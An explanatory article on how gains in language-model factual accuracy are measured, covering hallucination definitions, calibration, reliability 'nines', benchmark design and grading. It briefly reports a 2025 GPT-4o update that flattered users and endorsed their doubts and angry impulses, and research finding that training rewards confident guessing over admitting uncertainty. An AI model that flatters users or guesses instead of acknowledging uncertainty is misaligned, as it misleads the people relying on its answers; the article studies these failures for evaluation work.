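# How gains in AI factual accuracy are measured from one update to the next, and why the arrival of reliable AI is hard to date

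## What factual accuracy and reliability mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, one fragment at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their makers release new versions every few weeks or months and often report that the newest makes fewer factual errors than its predecessor. No laboratory is known to publish weekly error rates, so the public record consists of dated releases, each with its own test results.

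That record raises three questions. How can we measure a gain in factual accuracy from one version to the next? Why can't we use a falling error rate to predict when these systems will be reliable? And what evidence would prove that a system has reached a stated level of reliability?

Factual accuracy matters to users because the remaining errors are hard to spot. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* says mistakes slip through in plausible citations and mostly correct summaries, and that people may stop checking once the systems are right often enough. If they do, a system that makes fewer errors could still do as much damage as an older one that nobody trusted.

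### Claims, factual errors and grounding

A claim is a single checkable statement inside an answer. Most answers contain several, and they can differ in quality. Suppose a user pastes in a museum leaflet about the first ascent of Mount Everest and asks a chatbot for a summary, plus the cost of the expedition. The leaflet gives the climbers, the date and the expedition's leader. It also gives Edmund Hillary's birthplace as Wellington, which is a mistake, since he came from Auckland. The chatbot replies (leaflet and reply are both invented):

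"Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit on 29 May 1953. John Hunt led the expedition. The two men climbed from the Tibetan side. Hillary, a native of Wellington, received a knighthood the same year. I don't know what the expedition cost."

| Claim | Is it true? | Does the leaflet support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hillary and Norgay reached the summit on 29 May 1953 | Yes | Yes |
| Hunt led the expedition | Yes | Yes |
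| They climbed from the Tibetan side | No, from Nepal | No |
| Hillary was a native of Wellington | No, of Auckland | Yes |
| Hillary received a knighthood in 1953 | Yes | No |

The middle column records factuality, which is how well claims agree with the facts. The right-hand column records grounding, which is how well the documents a model received or cites support its claims. A factual error is a false or unsupported claim that the answer presents as true.

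The error rate of this answer depends on what is counted, so a published error rate means little unless its publisher explains what was counted. Two of the five claims are false, and two are unsupported by the leaflet, so either definition of an error gives a rate of 40%, though only one claim is both. Counting every claim that is false or unsupported gives three out of five, or 60%. If the unit is the whole answer, the rate is 100%, because the only answer contains an error.

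Researchers usually call a factual error a hallucination, but they disagree on what the word means. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers, applies it to "plausible but false statements". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucination, which conflicts with world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucination, which concerns the text the model was given. *HalluLens* (2025), a test suite, reserves the word for text inconsistent with the user's input or the training data, and treats disagreement with the world as a separate matter. Under the *HalluLens* definition, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data has not hallucinated, even though the user gets a wrong answer.

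Grounding can also fail when a model cites a real source but misreports its content. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test built on conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, describes a model that said a set of test questions covered time-sensitive knowledge and cited the correct paper. But that paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. A reader who checked only that the citation was real would have missed the error.

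### Abstention and calibration

In the last sentence of the Everest reply, the model abstained, meaning that it declined to give a specific answer. A response to a question with one right answer can therefore be correct, wrong or an abstention. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Judged by accuracy alone, the older model is better by two points, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

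Most of the newer model's improvement came from answering less. It attempted 48% of the questions and got 26% of all questions wrong, so 54% of its answers were wrong, compared with 76% for o4-mini. That is better, but still not dependable. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) state in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that a model that refuses every question avoids mistakes but provides no answers, so any fair score has to take refusals into account.

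To abstain at the right moments, a model needs a usable signal of confidence. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain that answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. To measure calibration, they group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a model gives 600 answers at 90% confidence and gets 480 (80%) right, and gives 400 answers at 60% confidence and gets 240 (60%) right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the weighted average is 6 points.

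A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues therefore separately measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates a model's successes from its failures.

### Accuracy and reliability

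Accuracy is the share of questions in a fixed prompt set that a system answers correctly. Reliability concerns the probability that a system will fail under stated conditions of use. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. For example, "This assistant states a wrong drug dose in fewer than one in a thousand questions from nurses on this ward" could qualify if someone had the data to support it. Such a claim sets a reliability level, which is the maximum probability of a defined failure. The use profile is the mix of tasks, users and conditions that the claim covers.

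A system's test score can differ from its probability of answering a particular question correctly. For example, two hypothetical systems could both score 99% on a test of 1,000 questions, ten of which concern drug doses for children. One has a 1% chance of failing on any question. The other always gets children's doses wrong and everything else right.

In service, the overall failure rate is the failure rate on each kind of question, weighted by how often that kind comes up:

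F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

where w is the share of questions of one kind and f the failure rate on it. In an accountant's office, where nobody asks about children's doses, the erratic system fails on 1% of questions and the blind-spot system on none. On a children's ward where half the questions are about doses, the erratic system still fails on 1%, while the blind-spot system fails on 50%. The test predicted both rates correctly only for users whose questions happen to resemble the test.

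If the erratic system's failures are independent, it will fail twice in a row on the same question only once in 10,000 tries, so asking again and comparing the answers exposes most of its errors. The blind-spot system will be wrong the second time too. But a hospital that knows about the blind spot can send dose questions to a pharmacist and use the system for everything else. It can't do this with the erratic system, whose errors can occur on any question.

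Rabanser and colleagues also object that accuracy scores cannot distinguish predictable failure on certain tasks from random failure at the same rate. Drawing on safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, they divide reliability into consistency (the same result on repeated runs), robustness (stable performance when conditions or wording change), predictability (confidence that matches results) and safety (limits on how bad a failure can be). Their measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the system's success rate on a task over repeated runs. The erratic system would score about 0.96 and the blind-spot system a perfect 1, because failing a task every time counts as consistent. A high score on one dimension does not guarantee that a system is safe to use, so a buyer needs to see each score separately.

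Real models show both patterns. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's model series, uses the term "factual instability" for a tendency to get a question right in one wording and wrong in another. OpenAI reports a case closer to a blind spot, in which a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong answers when asked for the title of one researcher's doctoral dissertation.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, and found that gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They used two sets of tasks and an overall score that weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally, and other weights would give other figures. The result still shows that capability and reliability can improve at different rates.

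### The nines

Engineers often express reliability in nines. A 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. In general, n nines correspond to a failure probability of 10⁻ⁿ, so each additional nine cuts failures tenfold. A service that gives a million answers a day will produce 100,000 bad ones at one nine, 10,000 at two and 1,000 at three. These gains are easy to miss in percentages. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but removes 90% of failures, just as going from 90% to 99% does.

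Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, described progress there as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes the same amount of work. He roughly estimated that his team got through two or three nines in five years. This is one engineer's rule of thumb, but it explains how an impressive demonstration can come many years before a dependable product.

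The number of nines, like an error rate, depends on the unit being counted. If each claim in an answer has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the rest, an answer with 20 claims has a 0.99²⁰ chance, about 82%, of being entirely right. That is two nines per claim but less than one nine per answer. For comparison, Rabanser and colleagues cite the target of the US aviation regulator, the FAA, of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is nine nines per hour of flight. A chatbot that suggests recipes doesn't need to be that reliable, but someone has to decide how many nines each use requires, and proving each additional nine takes a larger sample.

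### From training to release

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in a huge body of text, none of which is labeled true or false. OpenAI traces many factual errors to this stage. Spelling follows consistent patterns, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't infer the date if it rarely appeared in the training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) goes further, arguing that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. OpenAI says errors are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. The two positions are compatible because the 2023 argument applies to pretraining, and the paper notes that later training lowers the rate of false statements, at some cost to calibration.

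That later training usually has two parts. Developers first show the model examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. These aims can conflict. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model scores higher on average by guessing a person's birthday, even with a one-in-365 chance of being right.

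During training, engineers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, which they can test against earlier ones. A candidate for release then goes through offline tests on fixed sets of questions, safety tests and hands-on trials by staff. If the results look good, the company runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. After release, the process repeats for the next update. OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o, its main ChatGPT model at the time, in about a year.

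A bad update can pass every stage of review. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and angry impulses, and it began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. The offline tests had generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. At the time, it used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress, not to block launches. It later promised to treat problems with hallucination and reliability as possible grounds for stopping a launch.

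### The tested configuration

The same trained model can give different answers depending on how it is set up. It may or may not have web search. Its reasoning effort, the amount of working it writes out before answering, may be high or low. The company that runs the product also normally adds system instructions, text the model receives with every user message.

Fan and colleagues measured how web search affects hallucination rates. Averaged over their four fields, the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 60.0% without search to 30.2% with it, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode fell from 53.8% to 38.2%. The rate is a share of claims in three of the fields and a share of whole responses in programming. The companies have since replaced both models, but the results show that search can substantially reduce hallucinations, though the effect varies by field. In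 programming, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with search, at 29.0% against 25.7% without it.

More reasoning did not reliably help either. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 went from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Fan and colleagues suggest that models that reason more write longer, more detailed answers, and so make more claims that can be wrong.

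Companies also change these settings after release. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, explains why users found that its programming tool had become worse. In March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, and a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. In April the company added a system instruction to keep replies short, which one later test linked to a 3% drop in performance. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API saw no change, and Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problem. The complaints were about coding quality rather than factual accuracy, but they show that a product can get worse while its model's name stays the same.

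Pan and colleagues therefore require measured results for the exact configuration in use, and new tests of anything that a change to the model, its instructions or its tools may have affected. By that standard, the 30.2% rate measured for Opus 4.5 with web search is not evidence of how a product that runs the model without web search will perform. Without search, the measured rate was about twice as high.

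## What questions the tests ask

The choice of questions can change an error rate even more than web search does. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of about 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models on LongFact, a 2024 set of prompts that call for long answers on well-documented topics. On their own test, HalluHard, GPT-5-thinking had a rate of 64.8%. The models had no web search in either case. Part of the gap comes from the definition of an error, because HalluHard requires a supporting source for every claim. But its questions are also much harder, and many concern details that appear in few places online.

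An error rate depends on both the model and the prompt set. Test designers decide how obscure the questions are, how long the answers should be and whether the model may look things up. Many also keep questions that earlier models got wrong.

### Short questions with one answer

The simplest factuality tests use short questions with a single correct answer. The best known is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024. One of its 4,326 questions is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno).

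*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI built the set. Hired trainers wrote each question and its answer, and linked to a page that supported the answer. The answer had to be indisputable and could not change over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season. The trainers also read answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and dropped the question unless at least one model was wrong. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first's answer, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed.

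These rules make answers easy to grade, but they exclude most of what people ask a chatbot. A third of the answers are dates. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that does well on short questions will also write accurate long answers. The rule about wrong answers raises the error rate by design. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, but that figure doesn't measure how often it was right for its users.

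Wei and colleagues chose questions that OpenAI's models got wrong, which could have made the set hard only for those models. To check, they tested Anthropic's Claude models, which they had not used to select the questions. The best of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 28.9% correctly, so the questions were hard for other models too.

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) later found other problems with the set, which they describe in *SimpleQA Verified*. It contained 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, enough to move a model's score by nearly three points. They cut the set to 1,000 questions and tracked the score of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as they went. The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, so it is close to plain accuracy for a model that attempts nearly everything, as this one does.

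| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Remove ambiguous questions and conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
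| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Removing faulty questions and accepting approximate numbers raised the score by more than four points. Haas and colleagues then removed 73 questions that three older models had all answered correctly, to leave room for future models to improve. This lowered the score by nearly three points. The model was the same throughout, so every change in the right-hand column came from changes to the test.

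### Long answers with many claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. The ChatGPT of the time made about 35 claims per biography, and Wikipedia supported 58% of them on average.

That average depends heavily on whose biography the system had to write. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80% for people who appear often in training text to 16% for the rarest. In a test split evenly between these two groups, with biographies of equal length, its accuracy would be 48%. With nine well-known people for every obscure one, it would be about 74%. Min and colleagues sampled evenly across categories of people, so a user who asked mainly about celebrities would have seen fewer errors than their average suggests.

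They also found more errors towards the end of a biography than at the start. They suggest this is because biographies tend to open with facts that appear often in the training text, such as nationality and profession, and because an early mistake can lead to later ones. A test with one-line answers can't detect either effect.

Like a biography test filled with celebrities, LongFact covers topics that are well documented online. Fan and colleagues cite earlier research that found more hallucinations about subjects without a Wikipedia page. A rate of 1% on LongFact is therefore good evidence for common subjects but not for something like a local court ruling.

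### Answers tied to sources

Other tests measure how well a model uses documents or search results. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of four benchmarks that Google released in December 2025. One tests whether a model's answers are grounded in a supplied document, and another tests how well it uses web search. The other two cover questions about images and factual recall without search. The headline score is the average of all four.

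In the grounding part, people wrote requests about real documents, such as to summarize a French hospital's study of pregnancy after 40. The model must use only the document. A single unsupported claim fails the whole response. An answer also fails if it is too vague to be useful, such as saying a company's revenue fell because it "faced challenges". The writers avoided requests that required expert knowledge, mathematics or interpreting the author's intent. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can report a document's content faithfully, but not that it can analyze it.

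The search part has 1,884 questions that are hard to answer from memory. People wrote some of them, and each had to be a question that no single search would answer. Google generated the rest from Wikipedia and its own database of facts, often by chaining facts. For example, "What is the birthplace of John Lennon?" becomes "What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse?" Three people checked that each answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. Every model uses the same search engine, so the results don't depend on whose search product is better.

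The average of the four parts can rise even when the score on one of them falls. Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.8% overall, against 62.1% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search score rose from 63.9% to 83.8%, but the grounding score fell from 74.2% to 69.0%. A company that wanted a model to summarize its contracts would have had reason to stay with the older one.

### Conversations that require citations

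HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, combines long answers, citations and conversation. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions came from an existing verified set. A model wrote the medical questions from published guidelines and the research questions from the abstracts of papers, half of which had more than 1,000 citations and half between 5 and 30. Experts in each field reviewed the questions. One programming question asks for five Scala libraries that do a particular job, so a model that can name only three real ones may invent two more.

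Each conversation has three turns. The model answers the opening question and then two follow-ups. A second model plays the user and reads the conversation so far before writing each follow-up. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist, is wrongly described or doesn't support the claim. A true claim with the wrong source fails, so a hallucination rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the claims are false. Programming answers seldom cite sources, so a whole response fails if its code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

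To save money, Fan and colleagues based the published scores on 500 of the 950 questions: 100 each from law, research and medicine, and all 200 on programming. They checked up to five claims per answer. The table gives hallucination rates for the two models they tested both with and without web search.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning), no search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning), search |
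|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average rate of the 17 configurations tested. The highest was 85.1%, for GPT-5-nano, a small model without search. Search cut the rates most in research and medicine, where models without it had to cite papers and guidelines from memory. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search in law.

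For the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted bad references and unsupported content separately. Search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. With search, the cited source still did not support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's.

One cause was that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Claude also cited more encyclopaedias and GPT more research papers, which Fan and colleagues think probably explains the difference between the two models. If so, Opus 4.5 led partly because it chose sources that were easier to read, and those sources may not help a user who needs the original research.

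The number of turns in a test matters too, because a single-turn test can't show how hallucination rates change during a conversation. In the fields that require citations, the rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again. In programming, the rates fell as the conversation went on, because the follow-up questions usually moved from building something to fixing one part of it.

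### Conversations from production traffic

Test questions written by researchers may not resemble what users ask. A laboratory can avoid this problem by drawing on its production traffic, the real conversations that people have with its products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes three prompt sets for measuring factual errors:

- Factuality-heavy conversations, which represent ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts. This is OpenAI's main set.
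- Failures flagged by users, which are conversations in which people reported a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI removes identifying details.
- High-stakes prompts, which are difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

OpenAI reports the share of claims that contain an error and the share of responses with at least one. It warns that neither figure shows how common errors are in ordinary use. It chose prompts on which its models were likely to fail, to get a sensitive signal for research.

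Hard prompts make improvement easier to see. If an old model makes mistakes in 300 of 1,000 answers and its successor in 150, the difference is obvious. On 1,000 ordinary prompts, the same improvement might reduce mistakes from ten to five, which could easily be chance.

A large gain on a test made up of hard prompts can be a small gain for users. Suppose that 2% of conversations are as hard as the test, and that the old model makes errors in 30% of those and 1% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 1.58%. If a new model halves the errors in the hard conversations and changes nothing else, the laboratory can truthfully announce 50% fewer errors on its test, but the overall rate falls only to 1.28%, a reduction of 19%. Users would benefit more if easy conversations also improved, but the hard test alone can't show whether they did.

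The same OpenAI document reports a case, about safety rather than accuracy, in which a hard test and real use gave different results. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm that were designed to be difficult. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with users, and said it would investigate the difference.

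User reports also include only errors that people notice, so a set of flagged failures will tend to miss the plausible mistakes that do the most damage. It may overrepresent subjects that users already know well.

### Tests built from an old model's failures

A test built from one model's mistakes is likely to make its successor look more accurate, even if the successor is no better. Suppose an old model answers 10,000 questions. It always gets 400 of them wrong because of a blind spot. On another 6,000 it has a 10% chance of error each time, and it always gets the remaining 3,600 right. It makes 1,000 errors, 400 from the blind spot and 600 by chance. Its developer uses those 1,000 questions to test the next model.

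| Model | Errors on the 1,000 collected questions | Errors on all 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, first attempt | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Old model, asked again | 460 | 1,000 |
| New model with a different blind spot | 60 | 1,000 |

When the old model tries the collected questions again, it gets the 400 blind-spot questions wrong, but only about 60 of the other 600. Its error rate on the set drops from 100% to about 46%, even though the model hasn't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Results picked for being unusually bad tend to be followed by more typical ones.

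Now suppose the new model has lost the old blind spot but always fails on 400 questions that the old model always got right. It makes only 60 errors on the collected set, yet it is wrong just as often overall. Running the old model on the set again removes the effect of chance, and the comparison becomes 460 errors against 60. This still misses the new blind spot, because the set has no questions that could reveal it. To detect it, the developer needs new questions chosen without regard to either model's mistakes.

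Published results show signs of selection effects. Haas and colleagues used the failures of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose the hardest questions for SimpleQA Verified. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the original, while the average across 13 models barely changed. A newer model benefits from this selection only if its mistakes differ from its predecessor's. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored about four points lower on the new set, perhaps because they inherited weaknesses from the earlier Claude model, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored half a point higher.

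In Google's search test, the last filter removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. That model then had the lowest search score of the 15 in the main results, at 60.0%. It may be weaker at searching, but the filter could also have lowered its score. Cheng and colleagues took more care with the recall test, keeping only questions that five openly available models had all got wrong and leaving those models out of the ranking.

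The choice of test prompts probably doesn't explain most of the gain that OpenAI reported in August 2026. If it did, the new models should have improved most on the failures that users had flagged in earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol instead cut factual errors by roughly 60% on each of three sets, which were the flagged failures, factuality-heavy conversations and high-stakes prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, cut them by roughly 30% on the first two sets and by more than 60% on the high-stakes prompts. This is only indirect evidence, because OpenAI chose all three sets to be difficult.

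### Why test sets are replaced

A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer separate them. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) gave saturation of the older TriviaQA and Natural Questions sets as a reason for building a new one. SimpleQA is now saturated too for models with web search. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search, and Haas and colleagues report near-perfect results with tools on their version, SimpleQA Verified. The questions were still hard for models without tools in September 2025, when the top score on SimpleQA Verified was 55.6%.

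Wrong reference answers limit how high a model can score. When Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 SimpleQA questions to a third trainer, 56 answers were marked wrong. Fifteen of those were grading mistakes and 13 were the trainer's errors. The other 28 exposed faults in the questions, such as asking for the distance between two cities without specifying road or air. Wei and colleagues therefore estimated that about 3% of the set was faulty. A model that made no factual errors would score about 97%, and a score well above that would suggest that the model had access to the reference answers.

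The proportion of faulty questions can rise as a test becomes harder. If a question's reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so a filter that keeps questions models fail will tend to keep the faulty ones. After filtering for difficulty, Haas and colleagues checked the remaining 1,218 questions for ambiguity and conflicting sources and removed 145 (12%). Their criteria were also stricter, so the filter may account for only part of the increase from 3% to 12%.

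Contamination occurs when test questions and their answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers, and its score no longer shows how it would do on new, similar questions. Google keeps part of each FACTS set private and has Kaggle, its data-science platform, run every evaluation. This makes it harder to train on the test, but outsiders can't check the private questions for mistakes.

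In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) ask models about things that don't exist. They combine parts of real terms into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discard any that appear in a huge collection of text. If the terms leak into training data, Jung and Gonen can generate more. Any response that treats a term as real counts as an error. Six openly available models made this error 16.2% of the time when asked whether a term existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant.

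Questions about invented terms can only test whether a model abstains. The models that abstained most on these questions also tended to refuse more questions about real terms. Jung and Gonen argue that invented terms can stand in for rare real ones. But in a separate set of short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to abstain on invented artworks and papers than on obscure real ones. They suggest that a model has seen just enough about an obscure subject to guess. If they are right, a test of invented terms will miss some of the errors that users encounter.

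Replacing a test also interrupts the record of progress. OpenAI moved to harder safety tests after its earlier ones became relatively saturated, and it cautions against comparing new scores with those in older reports, because the questions, graders and policies have changed. A laboratory can restore the comparison by running old models on the new questions, as Haas and colleagues did with both versions of SimpleQA, but only while the old models remain available.

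## How answers are graded and turned into a score

After a model answers the test questions, a grader decides which answers or claims are wrong. The grader may be a person or another language model, and the grader's mistakes affect the published error rate. The rate also depends on how the laboratory counts refusals.

Short answers are the easiest to grade because the grader only has to compare each one with a reference answer, but even this takes judgment. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 short questions, one of which asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. The grader, a Google model, counts 24.8 as correct, 25 as partially correct and 28.0 as incorrect, and it records a reply such as "I'm not certain" as no attempt.

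Long answers usually have no reference answer, so the grader has to work out what the answer claims and then look for evidence on each point.

### Splitting an answer into claims

For FActScore, the biography test, Min and colleagues graded claims because whole sentences were too coarse. A sentence by ChatGPT contained 4.4 claims on average, and about 40% of its sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones. A language model drafted a list of claims for each biography, and hired annotators corrected the list. Other annotators then looked up each claim in English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant to the request. The score for one biography is

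supported claims ÷ all claims in the biography

and a model's FActScore is the average over the biographies it agreed to write. Every claim has equal weight, so a wrong middle name costs as much as a false criminal conviction.

Irrelevant claims lower the score because they stay in the denominator. Perplexity, a system with web search, often copied irrelevant search results. Counting only relevant claims would raise its score from 71.5% to about 85%, and ChatGPT's from 58% to about 65%. The gap between the two systems would grow from 13 points to 21.

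The way a grader splits an answer also affects the error rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes the company's instructions to its grader. Each claim must make sense alone, with names in place of pronouns, and a repeated claim counts once. In the accompanying example, a two-sentence reply about Barack Obama becomes six claims, including that he was president from 2009 to 2017. If the reply had given 2018 as the final year, one claim in six would be wrong, an error rate of 17%. A grader that counted sentences instead would report 50%.

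### Checking each claim

Grading a biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built automatic graders. The table compares the FActScores that people and three of these graders gave to the same biographies.

| Grader | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT without a source | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
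| LLaMA 7B with Wikipedia passages and a second check | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

ChatGPT graded claims poorly when it had no source to check them against. It marked 90% of the claims in its own biographies as true, though people could confirm only 58%, and its grades put Perplexity last instead of first. Giving it Wikipedia passages corrected most of these errors.

As a grader, the small LLaMA model came closer than ChatGPT to the human scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, although ChatGPT was better at judging individual claims. Most of ChatGPT's mistakes were approvals of unsupported claims, while LLaMA's wrong approvals and wrong rejections roughly cancelled out, except for Perplexity, whose score it underestimated by ten points. As a result, the 13-point gap between ChatGPT and Perplexity shrank to seven points with ChatGPT as the grader and three with LLaMA. A grader can also distort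 a laboratory's comparison of two versions of a model if it is more lenient with one of them.

The human scores contain mistakes too. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 Perplexity claims that annotators had labelled unsupported. Three of the labels were wrong, and in one more case Wikipedia was wrong and inconsistent. Five more claims were matters of opinion.

A grader that relies on one Wikipedia page will also reject true claims. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. The name is correct, but it appears on the film's page and not on Flaherty's. SAFE, a procedure from 2024, addresses this problem by searching the web:

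1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone, so that "the film" becomes the film's title.
3. It drops claims that are irrelevant to the question.
4. It writes a query and runs a Google search, by default five times per claim.
5. It decides whether the results support the claim.

Zhao and colleagues compared FActScore's automatic grader and SAFE with their own procedure, BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search on any claim Wikipedia doesn't support. Three people with full web access judged 786 claims from biographies, and their majority vote counted as the correct answer.

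| Procedure | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore's agreement with people was low partly because it checks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, while the people judged whether the claim was true. BAFE did better than SAFE with fewer searches. Zhao and colleagues suggest that short extracts from search results often lack context and that extra searches add noise. They tested the procedures only on biographies, so the ranking may not hold for other subjects.

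### How OpenAI graded GPT-5

OpenAI used two grading procedures for GPT-5. For prompts from LongFact and FActScore, its o3 model listed the claims in each answer. Copies of o3 then checked the claims ten at a time, with up to three web searches per claim, and marked each one true, false or unsure. The error rate can depend heavily on how a laboratory counts unsure claims. If 90 claims in 100 are true, four are false and six are unsure, the error rate is 4% if unsure claims count as correct and 10% if they count as errors.

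o3 was also one of the models under test. A grader may share a tested model's false beliefs, as ChatGPT did when it graded its own biographies, though web searches should reduce this risk.

For prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI used a grader with web access that marked major and minor errors. OpenAI checked the grader against people who independently judged claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

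Disagreement on 25% of claims is large compared with the error rates of 4% to 13%. The sample may have contained an unusually high share of doubtful claims. If it was typical, the grader must have accepted, and people rejected, at least 12% of the claims. Either way, a single agreement figure can't show how many errors the grader misses or how many true claims it wrongly rejects. The check also couldn't reveal errors in claims the grader failed to extract.

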